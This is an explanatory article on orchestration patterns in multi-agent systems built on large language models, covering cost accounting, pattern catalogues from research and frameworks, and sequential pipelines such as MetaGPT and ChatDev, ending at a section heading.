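# Orchestration patterns in multi-agent systems built on large language models

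## What an orchestration pattern is and how its costs are counted

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to a prompt. Developers often split a job among several instances of a model, give each its own instructions, and have them exchange drafts, criticisms or partial results. For example, *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) found that the coding agents of four major providers share one design, in which a main agent works in a loop and hands parts of the job to subagents. An orchestration pattern is a recurring rule that determines which agent acts when, what it sees, and how the system combines the outputs.

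A few patterns recur in multi-agent systems. Agents can form a pipeline, each working on the output of the one before. One agent can draft while another criticises, or an orchestrator can divide a task among workers. Several agents can take turns in a group chat, or answer separately and then vote or debate. All of these patterns usually need more model calls than one agent working alone, so when a multi-agent system outperforms a single agent, the gain may come from the arrangement or from the extra computation. Distinguishing these two explanations takes some care in choosing what to count.

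### From a model call to an agent

In a single model call, a program sends a prompt and the model returns text. The prompt usually contains a standing instruction, some context such as the dialogue so far, and the task. The model can only return text, so to search the web or run code, it writes a request that names a tool and its parameters. The surrounding software executes the request and can include the result in another call.

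The agent loop repeats that step. The model receives the task, requests a tool, receives the result and selects the next action. The loop continues until the model marks the task complete or the software reaches a limit. An agent is a language model running in such a loop with its own instructions, memory and, usually, tools.

The software has to supply the history again at every turn. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, each new prompt in Codex, the company's coding agent, includes the messages and tool calls from earlier turns, so the prompt grows with the conversation. It must fit within the context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model can handle in one call, including both input and output. Codex's command-line version handles long conversations by compaction, which replaces the history with a smaller representation once it passes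 a set length, according to InfoQ (2026).

Much of the case for using several agents starts from this limit, because a second agent brings a second context window. The case against also starts from it, because another part of the system has to send the second agent whatever it needs to know, usually in shortened form.

Systems also differ in who decides the next step. In a fixed workflow, the developer sets the sequence in advance, perhaps with conditional branches, and the models only carry out the steps. In other systems, a model chooses the next step and so determines how many calls the task will take. The typical "copilot" in Weber's survey falls between the two. Its router reads the user's request and picks one specialised worker, so a model chooses which worker acts, but each task takes exactly two agent calls. For coding agents, Weber lists the number of calls as open and unbounded.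 A developer can therefore estimate the cost of a workflow before running it, but can only state an upper limit for an open loop.

### Agents, environment, topology and policy

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, give a formal definition that covers both single agents and teams. An agent system is

$$S = (A, E, C, \Omega).$$

Here $A = \{a_1, \dots, a_n\}$ is the set of agents and $E$ is the environment they share, such as files, web pages or a game. $C$ is the communication topology, the graph of which agents can send messages to which others. $\Omega$ is the orchestration policy. The system is single-agent if $A$ has one member and multi-agent if it has more.

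Each agent $a_i$ has a reasoning policy (normally the language model), a set of possible actions (tool calls with their permitted parameters), a memory, and a decision function $\pi_i$ that maps its history to its next action. At step $t$ the loop runs as follows:

$$\alpha_{i,t} = \pi_i(h_{i,t}), \qquad o_{i,t} = E(\alpha_{i,t}), \qquad h_{i,t+1} = h_{i,t} \oplus (\alpha_{i,t}, o_{i,t}).$$

The agent picks an action $\alpha$ based on its history $h$, the environment returns an observation $o$, and the software appends the pair to the history. If the history then exceeds the token limit, the software truncates it.

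Kim and colleagues study four multi-agent topologies. In an independent system, $C$ is empty and the agents never communicate. A centralized system links each worker only to an orchestrator, while a decentralized one links every agent to every other. A hybrid system has the orchestrator's links plus some between workers. Centralized and decentralized systems differ little in their number of links when teams are small, but the gap grows quickly. Ten workers need ten links to an orchestrator, while ten agents all linked to one another need 45. The policy $\Omega$ specifies what the graph does not, including how to merge the workers' outputs, whether the orchestrator may override a worker, whether memory persists between rounds, and when to stop.

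It helps to distinguish control flow (who acts next) from information flow (who sees what). *Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of communication in these systems, makes a similar distinction between a system's architecture (who can talk to whom) and its strategy (when and in what order agents talk).

For example, a newspaper might use three agents to check the sentence "Bus ridership in the city rose 12 per cent last year". A finder looks up the figures, a calculator works out the change, and a sceptic looks for reasons the comparison might mislead.

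In a pipeline, the finder passes two numbers to the calculator, which passes "11.8 per cent" to the sceptic. If the source had a footnote about a new method of counting passengers, the sceptic never sees it. In a second version, the agents act in the same order but write to a transcript that all of them read. Control flow is unchanged but information flow is wider, so the sceptic might notice the footnote, though its prompt is longer. A third version starts all three agents at once and merges their reports. It may finish sooner, but the calculator has to find its own figures. In a fourth, an orchestrator consults the finder first, reads about the footnote, and may decide that the calculation is not worth doing. The three agents have the same instructions in all four versions.

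### Counting calls, depth, messages and memory

Kim and colleagues give cost formulas for their five architectures. In the table below, $k$ is the maximum number of loop iterations an agent may run (per round, if the architecture has rounds), and $n$ is the number of agents, excluding the orchestrator. $d$ is the number of debate rounds, and $r$ is the number of orchestrator rounds. For the hybrid system, $p$ is the number of peer communication rounds, and $m$ is the average number of peer requests in each of those rounds. $O(\cdot)$ describes how a quantity grows, ignoring constant factors.

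| Architecture | Model calls | Sequential depth | Messages | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | $O(k)$ | $k$ | 0 | $O(k)$ |
| Independent | $O(nk) + O(1)$ | $k$ | 1 | $O(nk)$ |
| Decentralized | $O(dnk) + O(1)$ | $d$ | $dn$ | $O(dnk)$ |
| Centralized | $O(rnk) + O(r)$ | $r$ | $rn$ | $O(rnk)$ |
| Hybrid | $O(rnk) + O(r) + O(p)$ | $r$ | $rn + pm$ | $O(rnk + pn)$ |

The leading term in the calls column counts the calls agents make to do their own work. The $O(1)$ term counts the final step that merges the answers, the $O(r)$ term counts the orchestrator's turn in each round, and the $O(p)$ term counts the exchange between peers. Memory is the total history that all the agents store.

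In a small example, $n = 3$, $k = 4$, $d = 2$, $r = 2$, $p = 1$ and $m = 2$, and every constant is one. In the centralized system, three workers each run four iterations per round for two rounds, which makes 24 calls, and the orchestrator adds two.

| Architecture | Model calls | Longest chain of calls | Messages | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Independent | 13 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
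| Decentralized | 25 | 9 | 6 | 24 |
| Centralized | 26 | 10 | 6 | 24 |
| Hybrid | 27 | 11 | 8 | 27 |

The second column here deliberately differs from the published depth row, which gives iterations for the single and independent systems but rounds for the other three. In this example, the published row would list a depth of 4 for the single agent and only 2 for the centralized team, wrongly implying that the team is quicker. Each round contains up to four worker iterations in sequence, followed by an orchestrator call, so two rounds take up to ten sequential steps.

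*When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) uses a simpler scheme, in which each agent makes one call per round. Over $R$ rounds, a single agent makes $R$ calls, a debate among three agents $3R$, and a centralized team of three specialists and an orchestrator $4R$. Kim and colleagues' centralized formula also gives $4R$ when $k = 1$ and $n = 3$. The scheme also covers a pipeline of planner, solver, critic and judge, which Kim and colleagues' table omits and which takes $4R$ calls. The hybrid system makes $4R$ calls too, even though its agents also receive feedback from their peers. That feedback has to go into a prompt, so any extra usage would show up in the number of tokens, not the number of calls.

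### Tokens, money and time

Calls are a poor stand-in for tokens because of the growing history. Suppose an agent's first prompt has $b$ tokens and every iteration adds $a$ more. Over $k$ calls the model then reads

$$kb + a\,\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

input tokens. With $b = 1{,}000$ and $a = 500$, one agent making twelve calls reads 45,000 tokens. Three agents making four calls each also make twelve calls, but they read only 21,000, because none of them carries the others' history. The saving depends on the agents not needing that history. Give each a briefing of 2,000 tokens, resent with every call, and the team is back at 45,000.

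If the provider can reuse cached computation from the previous call, the work grows linearly with the length of the conversation instead of quadratically, as InfoQ explains for Codex. But changing the list of tools invalidates the cache, and an early Codex bug caused cache misses by listing tools in an inconsistent order. Agents with different instructions and tools would have little to reuse from one another.

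Providers charge different prices for the tokens a model reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output). *Empirical Comparison of Agent Communication Protocols for Task Orchestration* (2026) priced its runs at 3 US dollars per million input tokens and 15 dollars per million output tokens. At those rates, each token an agent writes in an argument with another agent costs five times as much as a token it reads.

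Latency is the time from the request to the final answer. It differs from summed work when agents run in parallel. If three parallel workers take 20, 30 and 70 seconds and an orchestrator then takes 10 seconds to merge their results, the summed work is 130 seconds. The user waits only 80 seconds, because the orchestrator has to wait only for the slowest worker. The same four steps would take 130 seconds in a pipeline. Adding a fourth parallel worker that takes 60 seconds would increase the bill but not the latency.

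This is why the two systems with $4R$ calls above differ in speed. In each round, the pipeline makes four calls in sequence, while the centralized team makes only two in sequence. Yan and colleagues note that latency grows linearly with the number of turns when agents speak one by one. Letting agents speak at the same time avoids this wait, but an agent may then reason from an outdated version of its peers' work.

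Coordination overhead is the extra tokens, calls or turns that a multi-agent system uses relative to a single agent, and the unit matters. Kim and colleagues define it as

$$\frac{T_{\text{multi}} - T_{\text{single}}}{T_{\text{single}}} \times 100\%.$$

They put it at 285 per cent for centralized systems. Their text describes this figure as message exchanges in one place and as token budgets in another, but it matches the increase in their turn counts, from 7.2 to 27.7. The increase in token use could be very different.

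### Accuracy, variance and finding faults

Accuracy is the share of a task's problems that a system gets right by that task's own test. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, an answer to a financial question must be factually correct, and a plan in the game Minecraft must successfully craft an item. Because the tests differ, accuracy is much less comparable across tasks than within one.

Variance between runs is harder to find in the literature. Models usually sample their words with some randomness, so the same system can solve a problem once and fail on the next attempt. Measuring this variance requires repeating one task under identical settings, but published figures for spread often measure something else. For example, Kim and colleagues report a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of 0.32 on a web-browsing benchmark, computed across 45 runs with different architectures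 and models.

Ease of finding faults, or how easily a developer can trace a wrong answer to the step that caused it, has no standard unit. *Empirical Comparison of Agent Communication Protocols for Task Orchestration* records lines of code and cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a program. These are weak proxies at best, because a short program can produce a long conversation between agents that is hard to follow.

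Self-consistency is the simplest way to use more computation without any communication. A program samples several answers from one model and takes the most common one. Because the samples are independent, any improvement over a single answer comes from the extra sampling and the vote.

### Whether self-criticism makes a second agent

Researchers disagree about what counts as a single agent. Kim and colleagues count an agent that criticises and revises its own work as one agent, because all its decisions are made in one place. Yan and colleagues list "communication with self" among the kinds of communication inside multi-agent systems, although their examples also include other agents. Weber has the broadest definition, in which an agent is any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools, and is identified mainly by its prompt. Under this definition, a separate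 critic prompt would be its own agent, even on the same underlying model.

Whether a refinement loop is classed as single-agent or multi-agent affects what a comparison can show. In *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* the single agent refines its answer over several rounds, so a team has to beat a baseline that already includes revision. If that loop were classed as multi-agent, the baseline could be a single unrevised answer, which would be easier to beat.

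A workable way to tell one agent from two is to check whether they share a history. A model that rereads its draft in the same history, with all its earlier reasoning still available, is a single agent. A critic that has its own instructions and receives only the draft is a second agent, because it lacks whatever the first agent left out of the draft and has no earlier reasoning of its own that could bias its review.

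## How patterns are catalogued from papers and frameworks

Lists of orchestration patterns come from academic researchers and from companies. Researchers read papers or source code and sort the designs they find into categories. Companies describe the structures that their own frameworks support, or that they see their customers build. The lists contain between five and 46 patterns, and one system can appear under several names. Claims that a pattern is common or rare are usually based on such lists, so it helps to know how researchers make them.

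### From papers to patterns

Researchers first collect papers or code repositories that meet stated criteria, then extract every passage that describes how a system works. They give each passage a short label, such as "second agent reviews the draft", a step called coding in qualitative research. They then compare passages that share a label, merge labels that describe the same design, and split any label that covers more than one. Each remaining category becomes a catalogue entry that lists the situation the pattern suits, its benefits and its drawbacks.

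Liu, Lo and colleagues (2024) produced the list that others have built on, *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue*. They selected studies of agents by preset criteria, followed citations in both directions to find ones they had missed, and checked the quality of each, which left 57 studies. They then searched company websites and other non-academic material for real uses of each design, and ended up with 18 patterns.

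Each entry follows a template from software engineering. The entry for the "passive goal creator", for example, starts with the problem that users give ambiguous instructions but expect quick answers. The solution is a component that takes the request from a chat window, adds related information from memory and works out the goal. This is easy for users, but an unclear request can still mislead the agent. The entry ends with examples of existing systems that work this way.

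Most of the 18 patterns, such as the passive goal creator, need only one agent. Only four mainly describe how several agents work together: cross-reflection, in which one agent or model criticises another's work, and cooperation by roles, voting or debate. The rest cover tasks such as retrieving documents, filtering a model's inputs and outputs, and choosing between one plan and several.

### Sixteen patterns in 106 papers

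In *Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) used that catalogue to count patterns in one field. They drew papers from three earlier surveys and a keyword search that ended on 14 November 2024, and kept 106 that introduced a multi-agent system for software work. The results therefore mostly describe designs from 2023 and 2024.

After a trial on five papers, the first author coded the full set, and two colleagues reviewed the results until all three agreed. They used Liu and colleagues' categories and created new ones when none fit. The final 16 patterns include 14 of the original 18 and two additions, hierarchical and layered cooperation.

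Eight of the 16 patterns concern how agents work on or check an output:

| Pattern | What the label means | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-based cooperation | Each agent has a distinct role, such as analyst or tester | 49 | 46.2% |
| Self-reflection | An agent reviews and revises its own work | 36 | 34.0% |
| Cross-reflection | An agent reviews another agent's work | 14 | 13.2% |
| Debate-based cooperation | Agents argue for different views and converge | 5 | 4.7% |
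| Hierarchical cooperation | The system adds agents if a small group fails | 5 | 4.7% |
| Layered cooperation | Each layer of agents passes its output to the next | 4 | 3.8% |
| Agent evaluator | An independent agent measures others' output | 4 | 3.8% |
| Voting-based cooperation | Agents vote on proposed answers | 3 | 2.8% |

The other eight mostly concern tools, retrieval, planning and human feedback. The most common of the eight is the tool-agent registry (15.1 per cent), a central list from which agents pick tools.

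Most writers use "hierarchical" for an orchestrator that directs workers, but Cai and colleagues use it for escalation. Their example is FixAgent, a debugging system that gives simple bugs to a few basic agents and brings in more agents and tools only if those fail. The 4.7 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how many systems have an orchestrator.

A paper can carry several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. The 16 counts sum to 186, or about 1.75 labels per paper. FixAgent has four: role-based, self-reflection, tool registry and hierarchical.

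### Linking patterns to quality attributes

Cai and colleagues also recorded which qualities each paper's designers had in mind, using the categories of an international standard for software quality. For a quality $q$ and a pattern $p$, they calculated

$$P(p \mid q) = \frac{N(q,p)}{N(q)},$$

where $N(q)$ is the number of papers that consider the quality and $N(q,p)$ is the number that also use the pattern. The result means little until one compares it with how common the pattern is overall.

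Of the 97 papers that consider correctness, 33 (34.0 per cent) use self-reflection, the same share as in the full sample of 106, so designers who cared about correctness were no more likely to choose it. Role-based cooperation is slightly rarer among these papers (45.4 per cent) than in the full sample. Only nine papers don't consider correctness, which is too few for a useful comparison. Cai and colleagues nevertheless cite such overlaps when they advise designers to add reflection to support correctness. Their advice has better support from a separate experiment they mention, in which removing a code interpreter's feedback limited how well a model could correct its programs.

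The link between roles and modularity (the ability to change one part without disturbing others) is much stronger. Role-based cooperation appears in 36 of the 53 papers that consider modularity and in 13 of the 53 that do not. This is to be expected, since giving agents separate roles is one way to divide a system into parts.

Less obviously, 15 of the 29 papers that consider response time use self-reflection, although each revision has to wait for the last one. Cai and colleagues suggest that fixing a nearly correct program can be quicker than generating a new one. That may be true, but their coding of the papers records only what designers considered, not whether the systems became faster, more accurate or easier to maintain. The researchers also say their study cannot support causal conclusions.

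### A thesis and seventy code bases

Agha and Miqdad (2026), in *An Empirical Comparison of Multi-Agent LLM Architectural Patterns*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, reviewed 31 articles published between 2023 and 2026. They included technical reports and engineering blogs from companies such as OpenAI and LangChain. They gave a paper a label only if its own method used the pattern, so a mention in the background section did not count. This produced ten patterns:

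1. Role-based, with agents following standard procedures
2. Sequential, or pipeline
3. Centralized, with one supervisor
4. Human-in-the-loop
5. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which agents look up documents before answering
6. Tool-augmented agents
7. Hierarchical, with several layers of supervision
8. Feedback-driven
9. Blackboard, or shared memory
10. Knowledge-driven

The order is hard to interpret. Agha and Miqdad describe the hierarchical pattern as seventh by citation count, but their table cites five sources for nine of the patterns and six for the centralized one, which ranks third. They also acknowledge that a single researcher did the coding, so they could not measure whether another reader would have assigned the same labels.

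In *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, Wei (2026) studied software instead of articles. A harness is the program around a language model that runs its tools, manages its context and starts other agents. Wei fixed a list of 70 projects on 23 March 2026. Sixty-seven were open source, and Wei judged the other three from public material such as papers, technical documents and a leaked copy of source code. To qualify, a project normally needed more than about 500 lines of code and at least one working piece of infrastructure, such as tool integration or memory.

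AI agents helped search the code under a fixed protocol, and human researchers checked the passages the agents found and made the final decisions. In an audit of 15 projects, initial agreement was 94 per cent across all coded fields. This is better evidence of consistency than the other two studies offer, although it does not show how well coders agreed on subagent structure.

Each project received one label for its subagent structure:

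| Structure | Projects |
|---|---|
| No subagents | 21 |
| Orchestrator and workers | 13 |
| Delegation through a tool call | 12 |
| Subagents that can start their own subagents | 9 |
| Simple creation of a child session | 5 |
| Event-driven coordination | 5 |
| Decentralized swarm | 4 |
| Pipeline | 1 |

Reading a project's source code can reveal errors in how its developers describe it. Wei found explicit depth limits in the code of several projects that had appeared to allow deep nesting of agents.

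Pipelines are second on Agha and Miqdad's list but occur in only one of Wei's 70 projects. The difference between the samples probably explains part of this. A research paper usually presents a system for one job, so the designers can fix the steps in advance, while a harness has to handle whatever its users ask for. Practice may also have moved from fixed sequences towards delegation, but the two samples differ in too many ways to show a trend.

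### Translating the names used by frameworks

Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework lists five built-in patterns. In the sequential pattern, agents act in a set order, and in the concurrent pattern, they run in parallel. In the handoff pattern, agents pass control to one another, and in the group chat pattern, they share a conversation. In the Magentic pattern, a manager agent directs specialised agents and chooses the next step as the work proceeds.

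Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) also describes five patterns, but only the orchestrator appears in both lists. In Anthropic's version, the orchestrator starts a subagent for one bounded task, and the subagent ends when it returns its result. "Agent teams" also have a coordinator, but their workers persist and accumulate context over many tasks. In a generator-verifier pair, one agent drafts and the other checks, in a loop. On a message bus, agents publish events and receive those on topics they subscribe to. In the shared-state pattern, agents read and write a common store.

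The lists differ because Microsoft sorts patterns mostly by control flow, or who acts next, while Anthropic sorts more by information flow, including how long a worker keeps its context. Anthropic therefore separates subagents from teams, although a coordinator hands out the work in both.

Other frameworks add more terms. Agha and Miqdad describe LangGraph as a tool for specifying control flow as a graph, which developers can use to build pipelines or hierarchies. Wei describes CrewAI as a framework for role-based collaboration. Both descriptions fit more than one structure, since a graph can represent many structures and agents with roles can work in any order.

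The table below matches the remaining names. A dash means that a list has no close equivalent.

| Common term | Cai and colleagues | Agha and Miqdad | Wei | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Layered cooperation, in part | Sequential | Pipeline/stage | Sequential | – |
| Reflection by the author | Self-reflection | Feedback-driven | – | – | – |
| Reflection by another agent | Cross-reflection; agent evaluator | Feedback-driven | – | – | Generator-verifier |
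| Orchestrator and workers | Role-based cooperation, in part | Centralized; hierarchical | Orchestrator-worker; multi-level recursive | Magentic | Orchestrator-subagent; agent teams |
| Group chat | – | – | – | Group chat | – |
| Handoff | – | – | – | Handoff | – |
| Shared workspace | – | Blackboard | – | – | Shared state |
| Event-driven messaging | – | – | Event-driven | – | Message bus |
| Agents in parallel | – | – | – | Concurrent | – |
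| Voting | Voting-based cooperation | – | – | – | – |
| Debate | Debate-based cooperation | – | – | – | – |

Some of these matches are loose. "Concurrent" specifies only timing, so the agents might all answer the same question for a later vote or each work on a separate part of a job. A shared store resembles a group chat in that every agent can read it, but the agents need not take turns. Voting and debate appear in the academic lists but have no separate entry in either company's list, although a developer could build both from parallel agents or a group chat.

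### Problems with the catalogues

Most of the academic lists mix ways of coordinating agents with parts that a single agent could use. When Agha and Miqdad choose patterns for an experiment, they set aside six of their ten because these describe abilities of individual agents, or ways to specialise them, rather than how a system coordinates its agents. One of the six is the role-based pattern, which comes first in both their list and that of Cai and colleagues.

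They have good reason to exclude it. The three agents in the newspaper example kept the same roles in all four arrangements, so a coder could label every version role-based. That label would hide the differences in who acted when and who saw the footnote.

The categories also overlap, which affects the counts. Cai and colleagues describe SoA, a code-writing system in which a coordinating agent splits up a function and delegates the pieces to other agents, and MAGIS, in which a manager assigns programming tasks. Both have an orchestrator and workers, but the label they share is role-based cooperation. The "single-path plan generator" category also includes planners that allocate subtasks to other agents, although its name suggests a component. The published totals therefore don't show how often software-engineering systems used an orchestrator.

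The same system can receive different labels, even within one study. Cai and colleagues classify MetaGPT, a software-development system with agents in roles such as architect and engineer, as role-based and self-reflecting. Agha and Miqdad list it in their table as both role-based and sequential, but elsewhere in their thesis they call it hierarchical and, in one comparison, single-agent. They also changed their categories, first grouping centralized and hierarchical systems together, then separating them by the number of supervisory layers, and later treating centralized systems as a special case of hierarchical ones.

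It is also unclear which systems belong in the sample. Cai and colleagues meant to include only multi-agent systems, but one of the 106 they included is Reflexion, in which a coding agent examines a failed test and revises its own function. Whether that involves a second agent depends on how "agent" is defined. Their example of a tool-agent registry is odder still, since it is a sentence reporting that one chat model with tools outperformed two others.

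Dao, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Design Patterns*, criticize building catalogues from the bottom up. They argue that Liu and colleagues collect observed features without a theory of why the parts interact as they do, and that many of the entries are broad choices, such as which kind of planner to use, rather than solutions to specific problems between components. They instead start from system theory, divide an agent into five subsystems and derive 12 patterns. This could produce cleaner categories, but they demonstrate it on ReAct, a method in which a single agent alternates between reasoning and acting, so it is unclear whether it would sort multi-agent structures any better.

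Catalogues based on experience can be hard to check. *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (Milosevic and Rabhi, 2026) lists 46 patterns drawn from the pair's analysis of recent developments and their work on enterprise systems. It doesn't identify a set of papers or projects that others could check. Thirteen of the 46 patterns involve coordination among several participants. Milosevic and Rabhi take this share to reflect a growing need for coordination in working systems, but it only shows how many coordination patterns they chose to include.

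Even an accurate count would not show that common patterns work well. A pattern's frequency depends partly on which tasks the sampled papers cover. In Cai and colleagues' data, 8 of 11 papers on building whole software systems use role-based cooperation, compared with 19 of 49 on code generation, so a different mix of papers would change the overall figure. Designers also choose patterns for reasons other than measured performance. In 31 of the 106 papers, they say they wanted to imitate how people do the work. Anthropic reports that some teams choose a pattern because it sounds sophisticated.

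Finding out whether a pattern helps requires testing it against an alternative. Cai and colleagues recommend that designers who model a system on a human workflow compare it with a simpler system on the same execution budget, to see whether the extra stages are worthwhile.

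## Sequential pipelines

The newspaper's check on bus ridership can run as a sequential pipeline, with the finder, the calculator and the sceptic acting in a fixed order. The finder's prompt describes its role and lists the fields its answer must contain: the figures for both years, their source, and any notes on how the operator counted passengers. The answer is a structured output, a reply in a fixed format that ordinary software can read.

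A short program then checks that every field is present and that both figures are positive numbers. If either check fails, the program sends the record back to the finder with an error message. Otherwise the record goes to the calculator, which works out that a rise from 50.0 to 55.9 million journeys is 11.8 per cent. The program can recompute that percentage before the sceptic starts work.

Requiring a notes field makes it more likely that the footnote about the new counting method reaches the sceptic. But the program can only check that the field contains text, not whether the finder overlooked the footnote or copied a figure from the wrong table.

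Strict formats also introduce a new kind of failure. *MASLab* (2025) examined errors in AgentVerse, a system in which a model must list, in a set format, the agents to recruit. With a small model from the Qwen family, format errors caused 57 per cent of the failures on a set of mathematics problems. Stronger models probably make fewer such errors.

### MetaGPT and ChatDev

Two software-writing systems from 2023 are well-known early pipelines. Both imitate a software company, but their stages exchange different things.

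*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge et al., 2023) describes five roles that exchange documents. A product manager turns the user's request into a requirements document, and an architect turns that into a list of files, data structures and interfaces. A project manager assigns the pieces, an engineer writes the code, and a quality-assurance engineer writes tests. The engineer runs its own code and can retry up to three times if a test fails. Agents post their documents to a shared pool. Each agent subscribes to the kinds of documents it needs and starts when they have all arrived. An engineer can therefore read the requirements document as well as the architect's design, so information flows more widely than in a strict pipeline.

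*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides software development into design, coding and testing, and splits these phases into five subtasks. Two agents, such as a reviewer and a programmer, handle each subtask through dialogue. One gives instructions and the other proposes solutions, sometimes after asking for a missing detail such as the exact name of a software library. The pair stops after ten rounds, or earlier if two revisions leave the code unchanged. Only the agreed solution passes to the next phase.

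Hong and colleagues reported that MetaGPT solved 85.9 per cent of HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, on the first attempt. Letting the engineer agent run its code accounted for 4.2 points of that score. When they removed the other roles, the engineer alone scored 1.0 on a four-point scale for working software, while four roles together scored 4.0 at about one and a half times the cost. This test apparently covered only two tasks.

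The MetaGPT and ChatDev teams each found their own system better. When Hong and colleagues compared the two on seven tasks, human raters gave MetaGPT 3.75 out of 4 for working software and ChatDev 2.25. On their own set of software descriptions, Qian and colleagues found that 88 per cent of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41 per cent of MetaGPT's. Their overall quality score multiplies this share by the share of programs without placeholder code and by a measure of how similar the code is to the request. None of these three measures tests whether a program does what the user asked for.

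Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *E2EDev*, did test this. They took 46 web projects, listed 244 requirements that the software had to meet, and wrote 703 automated tests that imitate a user clicking and typing. They then compared several frameworks with a single prompt to the same model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the results were:

| Method | Requirements fully met | Cost per project | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
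| Single prompt | 48.7% | $0.015 | 53 s |
| ChatDev | 44.7% | $0.174 | 335 s |
| MetaGPT | 5.4% | $0.090 | 366 s |

ChatDev clearly beat the single prompt with only one of the six models, a 70-billion-parameter Qwen model, scoring 43.2 per cent against 35.8 per cent. MetaGPT's highest score was the 5.4 per cent in the table.

MetaGPT's score is so low that a mismatch with the tests may be part of the cause. The tests locate buttons and input boxes by fixed identifiers, so a working program can fail if an agent drops one. This seems plausible because the product manager repeatedly rewrote or compressed the requirements, despite instructions to restate them. On HumanEval, nearly 30 per cent of MetaGPT's outputs had the wrong function name. The engineer also often departed from the architect's file structure.

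A document can have the right headings and still have lost the user's requirements, even though Hong and colleagues introduced set formats partly to stop information from being distorted as it passed between agents. The extra stages did have one benefit in the E2EDev tests: analysing the main components before coding reduced the number of features that didn't work as the user had specified.

### A pipeline in a current framework

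In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a developer who has already defined the agents can build a pipeline with one line of Python:

`SequentialBuilder(participants=[writer, reviewer]).build()`

The stages run in the order of the list. Developers can put ordinary code between agents and pause the workflow so that a person can approve a tool call or comment on a draft.

By default, the workflow returns only the last agent's response, which may not be the output the developer wants. In Microsoft's example, a writer agent drafts an advertising line for an electric bike and a reviewer agent comments on it, so the workflow returns only the comment. To get a finished line, the developer would have to add an agent that revises the draft.

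### How delays and errors add up

Each stage of a sequential pipeline needs the output of the one before, so a task's latency is the sum of the stage times, and every check or retry adds to it. The pipeline can still have high throughput if its stages work on different tasks at the same time. With five stages of 20 seconds each, it can finish a task every 20 seconds, although each user waits 100 seconds for a result.

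An early error spreads for the same reason. If the finder copies the wrong figure, the calculator can do perfect arithmetic and still get the wrong percentage. Suppose that each of five stages succeeds 95 per cent of the time, that errors are independent, and that nothing repairs them. The chance that the whole pipeline succeeds is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77.$$

Now add a check after each stage that catches and repairs 80 per cent of the errors. Each stage then succeeds with probability $0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.80 = 0.99$, and the pipeline with probability

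$$0.99^5 \approx 0.95.$$

An imperfect check at every stage thus removes nearly four fifths of the failures, provided that it doesn't also spoil correct work.

An experiment in *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) also suggests that checks matter. A 400-line program modelled on MetaGPT completed 40 per cent of a set of programming tasks. An automatically generated variant with better context management completed 47 per cent, and a subsequent one with new verification steps completed 53 per cent. A later variant without verification completed 30 per cent, but other changes may also have lowered its score, since the original program did better.

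Errors in different stages are rarely independent. Some tasks are hard for every stage, so failures tend to fall on the same tasks, and a calculation that assumes independence is too pessimistic. Five stages that each succeed 95 per cent of the time could have an overall success rate anywhere from 75 per cent, if no two stages ever fail on the same task, to 95 per cent, if they always fail together.

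The calculation with checks is more likely to be too optimistic. A checker that runs on the same model as the author may share the author's misunderstandings. And if it compares the code with the plan, it will approve code that follows a wrong plan.

Both calculations also leave out the boundaries between stages. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, gave teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents an eight-step invoice calculation. Teams of two and four agents, with several consecutive steps each, succeeded in nine runs out of ten. With eight agents and one step each, all ten runs failed, always between steps seven and eight. Step seven's instructions were to pass on the tax unrounded, and step eight's were to round every figure once at the end. One agent had both instructions in the smaller teams, but in the team of eight they were split between two agents, who discussed rounding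 in every run and never settled how to do it. These agents worked in parallel and could message each other. Agents in a strict pipeline can't, so they would have had even less chance to resolve the problem.

A simple correction is to give each handoff its own success rate. If five stages and the four handoffs between them each succeed 95 per cent of the time, the overall success rate falls to $0.95^9$, or about 63 per cent.

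### Between planner and coder

In *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025) present the most detailed study of a single boundary between agents. They tested MetaGPT and two other systems in which one agent plans a program and another writes it. For problems that a system had already solved, they searched for rewordings that kept the meaning but made the system fail. They counted a reworded problem as a failure only if all ten attempts went wrong.

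The search caused failures on between 7.9 and 83.3 per cent of the previously solved problems, depending on the system, model and problem set. Because the search was designed to find weaknesses, a single ordinary rewording would cause far fewer failures.

Two software developers then read the plans and code behind 150 of the failures. In 113 of them (75.3 per cent), the plan was logically correct but the code did not carry it out. In 23 the plan itself was wrong, and in 14 the original problem was ambiguous. In one problem, for example, the task was to remove all duplicates from a list, meaning every number that occurs more than once. For the list 1, 2, 2, 3 the right answer is 1, 3. The planner wrote "remove all duplicates" without explaining the term, and the coder kept one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3.

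It is less clear that dividing the work caused these errors, because Lyu and colleagues did not run the reworded problems through a single agent, which might have misread "duplicates" in the same way. They also used old models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and the systems built on GPT-4o generally held up better.

To repair this, the researchers added a monitor agent that explains the plan's terms and edge cases to the coder and then checks the code once. They also had the system try several wordings of each request. The repaired systems solved between 40.0 and 88.9 per cent of the problems they had previously failed. In one representative setting, an attempt with MetaGPT took 18.4 seconds with the repair and 14.8 without it. Some of the improvement is probably luck, since the test used only problems that had failed ten times in a row, and a few of those would succeed in another ten attempts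 without the repair. But removing any one part of the repair lowered the success rate, so luck is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

### Passing on the last output or the whole history

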